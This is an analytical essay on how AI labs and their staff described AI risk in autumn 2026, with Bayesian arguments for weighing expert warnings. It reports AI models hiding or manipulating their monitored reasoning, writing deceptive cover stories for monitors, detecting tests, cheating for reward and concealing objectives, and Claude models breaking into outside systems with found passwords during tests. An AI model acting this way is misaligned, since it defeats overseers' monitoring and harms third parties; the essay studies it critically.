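Modern AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's staff look through it for signs of bad intentions. This works best if the company never rewards or punishes the reasoning itself, since a model then has no incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki says the method is weakening, partly because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. He says models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and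 can do more without writing anything down.

Only people inside OpenAI could know much of this, so it is the kind of information outsiders would want from an expert, but it is hard for them to check. Pachocki also wrote that Astra was significantly better aligned than the company's previous model, and that building defences against dangerous AI was a strong argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly. Someone trying only to frighten people would probably have left those points out.

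Coxon and Christiano fall between Hubinger and Pachocki. Coxon told Axios that models' ability to detect when researchers are testing them had gone from science fiction to "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Christiano had long thought AI could be dangerous but now saw a "meaningful risk" of people irreversibly losing control "in the very near term". His wording suggests he had become more worried about the next few years, much as Hinton and Bengio had in 2023.

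The July statement also fits the evidence explanation, because its signers came from competing companies that disagree about much else, and researchers at all of them could see AI taking over more of their own work. But without an anonymous survey that asked the same lab employees about risk in 2025 and 2026, we can't tell how many had changed their minds and how many had always been worried.

Lab employees may also be sincere but wrong. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, thinks Coxon acted in good faith and that a substantial group of lab employees, though perhaps not a majority, hold similar views. But he considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, and thinks people should debate cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks instead. He thinks many lab employees, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch because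 they work among people with "a religious energy" about AI.

Lambert also disputes the argument behind the warnings, which is that AI tools already speed up AI research and outperform people in some subjects, so they will improve themselves until they outperform people in everything that matters. He replies that human decisions will still slow progress and that AI remains weak at intuition and creativity, so each round of self-improvement will yield less than the enthusiasts expect. He admits that many of these researchers have forecast AI's progress better than he has. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Lambert already accepts that AI can surpass people at mathematics, so he and the researchers disagree about how far that success will spread to other kinds of work.

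His point about the atmosphere inside the labs is harder to dismiss. If colleagues persuade each other, agreement among a thousand of them is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand strangers who reached the same conclusion separately. But outsiders haven't seen the labs' internal results. The best way to separate the influence of colleagues from that of the evidence would be to show those results to qualified researchers elsewhere and ask what they think.

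### Warnings before a share sale

Critics suspected that the warnings served the interests of Anthropic, which was worth $965 billion in September 2026 and was preparing for what could be the largest public share sale in history. According to *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026), they reason that public alarm excites investors, because a technology that could end the world must be powerful. They also reason that alarm leads to regulation, which the frontier labs could shape to keep out newcomers, much as Vance had suggested in 2025.

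Coxon's case does not fit this theory well. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests, and he left after four, according to Axios' *Scoop*. If he had wanted to profit from Anthropic's share sale, he could have waited two months and then published the same posts. So his resignation, like Hinton's, was a costly statement. He was also leaving the industry.

Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, so he would benefit if alarm raised the value of every AI company. But he had accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would hurt OpenAI's business. By criticizing the company, he also risked being prevented from selling his equity, because OpenAI's 2024 promises still let it decide when former employees could sell.

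Some sceptics thought Coxon was part of a political campaign. Parker Thayer, a researcher, found that accounts belonging to people worried about extinction had spread Coxon's posts in the first few minutes. He linked the accounts to organisations funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who have both invested in Anthropic, and thought the timing was suspiciously close to Sanders's bill. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, agreed that someone had long been preparing a "psy op". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, used a similar word on his podcast.

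There was probably some coordination. The *Wall Street Journal* had arranged an exclusive story with Coxon in advance, and Lambert suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups about his plans and asked them to share his posts. Lambert calls this normal practice and doubts that anyone expected the posts to spread so far. Coordination could help explain why so many people saw the warning, but it doesn't show whether Coxon believed it. Investors who wanted to raise the price of their Anthropic shares would also have had little reason to promote a post accusing Anthropic of gambling with people's lives.

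Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so he had more to gain from a successful share sale. Yet he publicly admitted that the company had no plan for its central safety problem, which a cautious investor would want to know about. He had given similar warnings when Anthropic was a small company without a product, so the share sale can't explain why he held that view. At best, it weakly explains why he repeated it.

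The publicity theory is more plausible for the companies and their leaders. By the time Amodei published his essay, tens of millions of people had seen his own staff agree with Coxon, so disagreeing might have done Anthropic more damage than agreeing. The slowdown he proposed would also have restricted its competitors. Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on the day Pachocki called for restraint, OpenAI announced that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked. The same figure that worried Pachocki could excite investors.

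New York State Assembly member Alex Bores suggested looking at what the companies pay their lobbyists to do. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while their lobbyists and trade associations work for the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Yet Pachocki's essay recommends mandatory safety standards and names outside auditors as one way to enforce them.

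Pachocki may well mean what he wrote, since he doesn't run OpenAI's lobbying. The company might also prefer national audits to different rules in each state, as it argued in 2025. The essay is evidence of what OpenAI's chief scientist thinks about the danger, but a legislator should not treat it as a promise of the company's support. OpenAI's lobbying is better evidence of what rules it will accept.

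Other critics objected to the whole subject. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed on the public. Like the similar charge in 2023, this may be a fair criticism of newspaper coverage, but it doesn't show that the researchers are insincere. The worry about extinction is also older than the AI companies.

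### From "hoax" to guardrails

Trump's tone changed several times that autumn. On Sunday 13 September, he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He rejected a slowdown but accepted that the government could add guardrails (Ingham, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*).

A day later Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He put fears about AI in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. He then phoned in to a technology conference and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant it as an insult to their business sense, but it is a reasonable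 argument for their sincerity, because if the rules really would ruin the labs, asking for them can't be a way to make money.

By 29 September the president had signed an accord with the leaders of AI companies that included internal and external reviews of their technology. He described it as letting them "self-police", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In early November he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the risks were manageable, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). The Chinese news site ifeng adds that he was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards and didn't mind guardrails, though he said little about what they would be.

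The same man was speaking each time, so differences in who spoke can't explain these changes. Public opinion is a more likely cause, with two-thirds of Americans disapproving of his record on AI and congressional elections due on 3 November. The companies' warnings and the summer's incidents may also have influenced him.

Trump's position on AI changed less in the eight weeks between his "hoax" posts and the November interview than those two sources alone suggest. He had already accepted the idea of guardrails the day before he posted about the hoax. His main objection to slowing down also stayed the same. In both September and November, he argued that the United States must not fall behind China.

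## Autumn 2026: what the same companies tell different audiences

In autumn 2026, Anthropic described the dangers of AI to investors, the White House, legislators and the public, while some of its employees did so anonymously to reporters. OpenAI addressed most of the same audiences. The political climate and the evidence changed much less over those weeks than they had between 2023 and 2025, so large differences in wording probably come from the audience or the speaker.

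The table shows the closest matching claims side by side. OpenAI's entries on safety and lobbying come from Jakub Pachocki's essay and from the New York legislator Alex Bores.

| Audience | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Had not yet gone public |
| Readers of safety reports and essays | August: risk from misaligned models is "low", up from "very low" | September: a key safety method is weakening, though the newest model is better aligned |
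| White House | Voluntary controls and audits | Voluntary controls and audits |
| Legislators | Break-ins by Claude came from badly configured tests (later walked back) | Worked against mandatory outside audits in several states |
| Reporters, through a spokesperson | "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" | New safety requirements could slow releases |
| Reporters, anonymously | Unreleased models are hard or impossible to control in tests | The same (the sources spoke about both companies) |

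### What Anthropic told investors

An American company must file a prospectus, called an S-1, before it first sells shares to the public. Lawyers list many risks in it because investors who lose money can sue if the company left out a serious one, but have little to complain about if a listed risk never materialises. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that such long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

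Anthropic's list of risks was still unusually long. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it filled 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But the list from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ran to 50,400 words, so length alone is a poor sign that a company thinks its product could end the world.

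*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning about existential risks and its acknowledgement that people inside the company share the concern. Anthropic also told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research, which misaligned models could undermine. It said the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also said the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

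Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of share sales. Mowshowitz (2026), a newsletter writer, reaches almost the opposite verdict in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, saying that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Both are right, because Mills compares the prospectus with other prospectuses, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's people say elsewhere. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September he also warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet. The word "could" in a prospectus doesn't distinguish a 25% chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

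Fear of lawsuits can't directly explain the warning about extinction, since extinction would leave no shareholders to sue. But if a Claude model caused a huge cyberattack and the share price collapsed, investors' lawyers would quote the public warnings of Amodei and Evan Hubinger against a prospectus that had omitted them. Anthropic had said so much in public that it probably had little choice but to repeat some of it in the prospectus.

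Before the filing, a website called The State of AI predicted that lawyers would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. The lawyers often did so, though they kept the word "existential". For example, Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, and listed the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm, any of which "could adversely affect our business".

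The prospectus is more informative about past incidents than about hypothetical dangers, because a company can list a danger without believing in it but would risk a lawsuit by inventing or misdescribing an incident. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, collected more credentials and reached someone's personal information.

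### The same break-ins, described to Congress

Anthropic also wrote to Congress about what appear to be the same incidents, in which Claude had hacked outsiders. It said they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", meaning that staff had set up the tests badly, and not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company later backed away from this explanation.

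Anthropic was more careful in the prospectus, where it told investors only that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. In the letter to legislators, it said what had caused the incidents.

Anthropic's August risk report, written mainly for people who follow AI safety, was franker. The company had seen models perform "misaligned actions in an effort to complete difficult tasks", according to a news report carried by the trading platform Webull. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also said it had become less confident that the risk from AI automating its own research was low, because models were starting to reach the maximum score on the company's most concrete tests.

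The letter and the risk report can both be true. A model told to break into a practice target might attack a real company while pursuing the goal it was given, which would be a misaligned action without a misaligned goal. But a legislator who read only the letter would think Anthropic needed to fix its tests, while someone who read the risk report would think it needed to fix its models. This is the closest to a contradiction of all the differences that autumn. Anthropic had an incentive to emphasize the tests in the letter, because it was trying to influence a law and a badly configured test is a weaker argument for strict rules than a misbehaving model.

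Safety reports are biased too, because they describe models that a company is selling or about to sell, and an overall risk rating of "high" would be awkward. The details are often less reassuring than the rating. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic reported in February that two Claude models had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways" during tests. The company still judged the overall risk to be low. Mowshowitz notes that METR, an outside evaluator, questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low.

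A low rating also needn't conflict with a warning about extinction, because the safety reports rate today's models and the most serious warnings in the prospectus are mostly about future ones. Hubinger made a similar distinction when he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. He stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

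Anthropic's lobbying on AI laws is harder to reconcile with its warnings. That autumn, someone leaked a federal bill the company had drafted. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and that it would override so much state law that passing no bill might be as good. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that the government would also have to meet an extremely high standard to block an AI system.

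In his 2025 op-ed, Amodei had already suggested replacing state laws with a federal standard. Making it hard for the government to block a system is further from his position in 2023, when he told senators that new models should have to pass safety tests before release. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the letter to Congress better.

### What the companies promised the White House

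On 29 September, Amodei met President Trump at the White House along with executives including Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the six companies signed an accord promising internal controls, audits and board oversight. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) uses the phrase "morally binding", which meant that nobody could enforce the accord in court. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until auditors publish something, the accord is evidence of what the companies were willing to promise, but very weak evidence of how dangerous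 they think their models are.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Less than three weeks earlier, Amodei had called for slower development. He had also asked for more outside scrutiny, so the accord gave him part of what he wanted, and signing it didn't require him to take back the rest.

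Anthropic had strong reasons to look cooperative. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to allow all lawful military uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a national security risk, and in September a divided appeals court upheld the label. The White House ceremony had played down this conflict. In its prospectus, however, the company warned investors that its position on AI safety could bring "political backlash", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

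OpenAI promised the president voluntary outside audits after it had, according to Bores, worked against state proposals to make them compulsory. It may prefer one national rule to many state ones, or it may want to be able to stop the audits later. If a federal bill proposed compulsory audits, OpenAI's response would help show which is true.

### Anthropic's changed pause commitments

Anthropic told investors and the White House much the same thing, that it would not slow down by itself. After the accord, it said that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz found that Anthropic, in its prospectus, was willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company but wanted any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

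Since 2023 Anthropic has had a "responsible scaling policy", which links the capabilities of its models to the safeguards they need. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't make its own models acceptably safe, whatever its competitors were doing. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. In the new version, Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on several developers. The policy now sets out what Anthropic plans to do and what the whole industry ought to do.

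The strength of this argument depends on how competitors respond to a pause, as some invented numbers show:

1. Suppose three labs each have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96³ = 11.5%.

2. If one lab pauses and the other two carry on as before, the chance falls to 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%. Pausing alone removes about a third of the danger.

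3. If the other two take over its customers and hurry, so that each now has a 6% chance, the total is 1 − 0.94² = 11.6%. The pause has achieved nothing.

Anthropic's reasoning fits the third case, though its critics could reply that the second is just as likely. Another difficulty is that every lab can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. That is a good reason to seek an agreement between companies, as Anthropic has done, but it also means the public now depends on an agreement that doesn't exist.

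The old and new versions of the policy conflict because the company changed it over time, not because it told different audiences different things. A difference between audiences appeared later, in September, when Anthropic cited the responsible scaling policy as a safeguard in its answer to Jacob Coxon's accusations. City AM told readers that the policy "sets out when to slow development", but few of them would have known that Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop unilaterally seven months earlier.

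### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, its critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

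The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which published the 2023 extinction statement, also organised this one, but it described its role differently to different audiences. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it said it had "joined a rare coalition". Six days later, in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) told newsletter subscribers that the statement was "led by CAIS" and had more than 1,000 signatories.

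The coalition was still broad. It included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Nate Soares of MIRI signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Dietterich, who had objected to the AI Impacts survey's questions about extinction. As with the pause letter of 2023, a signature is weak evidence of how likely the signer thinks extinction is. The text doesn't mention extinction, and someone could sign out of fear of AI, fear of one company's power or dislike of hypocrisy.

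*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the three charges behind the statement. One is that Anthropic warns the public about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Mowshowitz also read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A person can sincerely believe both that this is dangerous and that a company that doesn't do it will be overtaken. But Anthropic talks to the public mostly about the danger and to investors mostly about the advantage.

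The signers wrote that Anthropic had "quietly" weakened its pledges. It did weaken them, but it explained the change in the policy itself. The charge that it lobbied to weaken safety bills is partly fair. Anthropic secured amendments that softened California's SB 1047 in 2024 before cautiously backing the bill, but it also supported SB 53 when the White House was hostile to such laws.

Anthropic defends itself by saying that it is creating a "race to the top" by proving that a careful company can succeed, which pushes others to compete on safety (spokesperson quoted in Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Replying to Calvin in October, Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost the company a good deal, including its support for SB 53, strict biological safeguards, the delayed release of Mythos and the dispute with the Pentagon. He thought these decisions far outweighed the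 mistakes. Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions were expensive but suspected that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to act.

The signers singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Such criticism gives companies a perverse incentive to keep quiet about risk, since a company that had never warned anyone could not be accused of ignoring its own warnings. By then, David Sacks had said that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, and the Center for AI Safety had said that the company was increasing it.

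### What staff told Axios

On 24 November, five days after the share sale, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported on debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, based on interviews with more than two dozen sources familiar with them. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe such models can be released safely. Recent advances in mathematics, science, hacking and AI research had shocked researchers, and the companies found in internal tests that the models were hard, and perhaps impossible, to keep under control.

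The sources described two technical problems. The first is that companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around safety measures. The second is that the most advanced models now sometimes hide their written reasoning or write a deceptive "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

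Some sources thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and give outsiders access only through particular products. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

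OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the replies Mills reports, neither spokesperson disputed that the companies have models they are struggling to make safe.

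This is important evidence of what some insiders believe, but it doesn't show how many believe it. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees. If 1% of them thought its models could never be safely released, that would be more than 50 people, about twice the number Mills spoke to. Mills's sources also included people outside the companies, and Mills gives no figure for "many" and doesn't separate the two companies' staff. People who are content with their employer also have less reason to talk to a reporter.

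Anonymity protected these sources from their managers, but it also meant that nobody could hold them to what they said. A company can be sued for false statements in its prospectus, whereas an unnamed employee who exaggerates loses nothing. Having multiple sources gives some protection against exaggeration, as long as they hadn't all heard the same story from the same colleague.

What sources say also depends on what the reporter asks about. For the article on Anthropic's culture, Nolan spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. He asked them about a different topic, and their criticism was much milder. They said Anthropic had at times struggled to hold on to its concern for safety as it grew. The harshest remark in that article came from a named source, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the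 most likely company to get everyone killed". He no longer worked for a lab, so anonymity would have gained him little.

### Are the leaders calmer than their staff?

The companies' leaders do not give lower estimates of the probability of catastrophe than their staff. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% starts at about Hubinger's estimate, and none of the sources Mills quoted gave a higher one. Leaders also agree with staff that oversight is getting harder. Sources described deceptive "cover stories" to Mills, and Anthropic told investors, less bluntly, about models concealing their objectives. Pachocki had published a similar concern under his own name in September. Sam Altman called a proposal by Pachocki for industry-wide limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

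Company documents describe AI risk in milder terms than the companies' leaders do. "Low" in a risk report, "could" in a prospectus and "misconfiguration" in a letter to Congress give a milder impression than Amodei does in an essay. Lawyers and policy staff help write such documents, and each document has to serve a purpose besides informing the reader.

There may also be a real disagreement about the unreleased models. Staff told Mills in November that these models were close to uncontrollable. Anthropic's "low" rating dates from August, before some of the advances that shocked the staff, so the two claims would contradict each other only if Anthropic also rated the models they described "low". Its next risk report should be worth comparing with the Axios account.

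Executives and staff differ most clearly over what to do. Amodei and Altman want the industry to slow down together and want to keep building in the meantime, while some of their staff want to stop now. That may be what employees mean when they call executives out of touch. A chief executive who puts the risk at 25% and keeps training new models could well seem less worried than an engineer who puts it at 10% and would stop.

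## How much to discount what experts say

Readers of Anthropic's prospectus, its letter to Congress and its employees' anonymous remarks in autumn 2026 had to decide how much to believe each one. That means working out what the speaker privately thinks, and then judging whether that view is right. Political climate and self-interest mostly affect the first step.

### What a warning reveals about the speaker

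A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a statement is if the speaker holds a given belief than if they don't. If worried experts are eight times as likely as unworried ones to warn the public, a warning has a ratio of 8. A listener who hears the warning multiplies 8 by the odds they previously gave that the expert was worried.

Counting people makes it easier to see why this works. Suppose 100 of 200 experts privately think the risk from AI is high, so a listener who knows nothing else about an expert puts the chance that she is worried at 50%. In a climate that punishes alarm, suppose 40 of the worried experts warn the public, along with 5 unworried ones who perhaps want attention. Then 40 of the 45 experts who warn are worried (89%), compared with 60 of the 155 who stay silent (39%).

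The table compares this with a climate that rewards alarm. All the figures are invented.

| | Alarm punished | Alarm rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Worried experts who warn | 40% | 90% |
| Unworried experts who warn | 5% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio of a warning | 8 | 1.8 |
| Chance that someone who warns is worried | 89% | 64% |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Chance that someone silent is worried | 39% | 17% |

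When experts suffer for voicing alarm, a warning is strong evidence that an expert is worried, but silence is only weak evidence that she isn't. When experts benefit from voicing alarm, silence is more informative than a warning. Someone who guessed each expert's view from whether she spoke would be right for 135 of the 200 experts in the first climate and 140 in the second, so overall, whether experts speak is about equally informative in both.

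The number of warnings is a much worse guide. If the climate switched from rewarding alarm to punishing it, warnings would fall from 140 to 45 even if no one changed their mind. A legislator who heard two-thirds fewer warnings in 2025 than in 2023 could not conclude from this that experts had become less worried.

Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, describes a related argument by the political scientist Randall Calvert that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's can't. Calvert's *The value of biased information* (1985) also showed that a rational decision-maker may do well to consult sources that share her leanings.

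The table shows how this can make sense, even though it sounds like a way to hear only what one wants to hear. Suppose a senator who dislikes regulation will call a hearing only if she is at least 80% sure that an expert is truly worried. A warning from an expert in the second column can't change her decision because it makes her only 64% sure, but one from an expert in the first column, who has strong reasons to keep quiet, can make her 89% sure.

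Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, apply similar reasoning to politicians. Voters find it hard to tell whether a policy reflects the facts or the politician's ideology, so a hawk who makes peace can be more convincing than a dove. But a statement's credibility depends on the speaker's incentives at the time, not their reputation. Senator Ted Cruz had opposed AI standards in 2025, so his "scary as hell" remark in September 2026 seemed to go against his own interests. But by then opposition to data centres had spread widely among voters, and expressing alarm about AI may have carried little political risk for him.

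The result also depends heavily on how often unworried people give warnings. If 10 of them warn in the first climate instead of 5, the ratio halves to 4 and the 89% falls to 80%. This is why costly statements are so informative. Jacob Coxon gave up equity two months before it vested to say that he was worried, and few unworried people would do that.

Listeners often can't tell which climate a speaker faces. Lab employees who spoke out in September 2026, for example, risked angering the White House but could expect sympathy from the public. A listener who thinks the two columns are equally likely should average their rates before taking the ratio. The averages are 65% for worried experts and 27.5% for unworried ones, so the ratio is about 2.4, and a warning raises the probability that the expert is worried from 50% to 70%.

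What a speaker has said before also matters. Evan Hubinger had warned about extinction for years, so his 2026 warning was good evidence that he meant it, but it gave little reason to think anything had changed.

### Whether the speaker is right

Sincere experts can be wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts of a certain kind are worried in 60% of cases where a danger is real and in 40% of cases where it isn't. A listener who starts at 50% on the danger and learns for certain that such an expert is worried should move to 60%. If all the listener has is a public warning in the climate that punishes alarm, the calculation is:

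0.89 × 60% + 0.11 × 40% = 58%

The warning made the listener 39 percentage points more confident that the expert was worried, but only 8 points more confident that the danger was real. If experts were better judges, worried in 90% of cases where the danger is real and 10% of cases where it isn't, the same warning would raise the chance that the danger is real to 81%. The experts' ability to judge the danger therefore matters far more than this expert's sincerity, though arguments about AI warnings tend to focus on sincerity.

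For AI, the best available check, though an imperfect one, is how accurate an expert's shorter-range predictions have been.

Consulting more people helps if they make different mistakes, because averaging their judgments cancels errors in opposite directions but keeps the errors everybody shares. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), averaging reliably improves on the typical individual when judgments are largely unbiased and independent. It adds that these conditions can fail, for example among people predicting sports results, who tend to be wrong in the same direction.

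### Why a thousand signatures weigh less than they seem

The July 2026 statement by lab employees had 1,171 signers, according to a later count on its website. Many of them work for the same few companies, read the same papers and study similar models. If one of them has misjudged the danger, the others may well have made the same mistake.

The size of this effect follows from a formula:

1. Suppose *n* people estimate the same thing. Each person's error has variance *v*, a measure of how widely errors spread, and any two people's errors have correlation *r*.

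2. The variance of their average is *v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*.

3. The average of *m* fully independent people would have variance *v* ÷ *m*.

4. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent people: *m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 1,171 signers with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 1,171 ÷ 118, or about 10. Adding more signers barely helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, which is 10 here. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) derives the same formula and ceiling for experts who state probabilities. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found that such ceilings "tend to be remarkably low".

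| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 13 signers | Effective number, 1,171 signers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 1,171 |
| 0.01 | 11.6 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The Right to Warn letter of 2024 had thirteen signers, and the July statement had ninety times as many. If the correlation between signers' opinions is 0.1, the July statement carries less than twice the weight of the letter.

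Nobody has measured the correlation among lab employees. According to counts quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026), 546 signers worked at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google as of the evening of 28 July. These were about 10%, 3% and 2% of the staff LinkedIn listed for each company. The large number from Anthropic probably raises the correlation, while the mix of rival companies lowers it.

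Personal comments from 76 signers also help us judge how much to discount their views. Dawn Song of Meta cited her own tests, in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of measuring AI capabilities. People who give reasons from their own work are less likely to share an error than people who repeat an argument they all read.

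In the formula, *r* is the correlation between people's errors, not their opinions. Two doctors can agree on a diagnosis because both read the scan correctly, without either copying the other. Estimating *r* would mean checking whether the same experts were wrong in the same direction on questions whose answers are now known.

Ten independent experts would still be a good deal of evidence. If each expert's statement multiplied the odds of danger by 1.5, all ten would multiply them by about 58 and raise an estimate of 10% to more than 85%. The July signers endorsed something milder, the option of slowing down, so each signature should probably multiply the odds by less than 1.5.

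The formula also applies to averages, and *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) cautions against using it for majority votes. Suppose 1,171 voters each have a 60% chance of being right. There is a 10% chance that they all copy one source, and otherwise they judge independently. If they judge independently, the majority is almost certain to be right, so its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 60% = 96%. A majority of eleven independent voters would be right only 75% of the time. A petition differs from a vote, though, because nobody can sign against it.

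Unanimity can mislead as well. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated fourteen advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If the advisers were independent, all fourteen would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. When the hidden scores that determined whether each was right had a correlation of 0.5, all fourteen were wrong about once in 66 questions.

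### How well people discount in practice

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people discount advice enough when they know the adviser has a conflict of interest. Students guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing them for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students examined the jars closely and advised them. The researchers paid some advisers when the guess was accurate and others when it was too high. They told one group of guessers that their advisers were paid for guesses that were too high. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages.

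| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, secretly | Paid for high guesses, openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between advice and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Error in guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

When advisers' conflict of interest was disclosed, their advice was almost $8 higher than that of advisers paid for accuracy, but guessers increased their discount by only about $4. Disclosure seems to have made the advice worse. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that others felt free to mislead people who had been warned.

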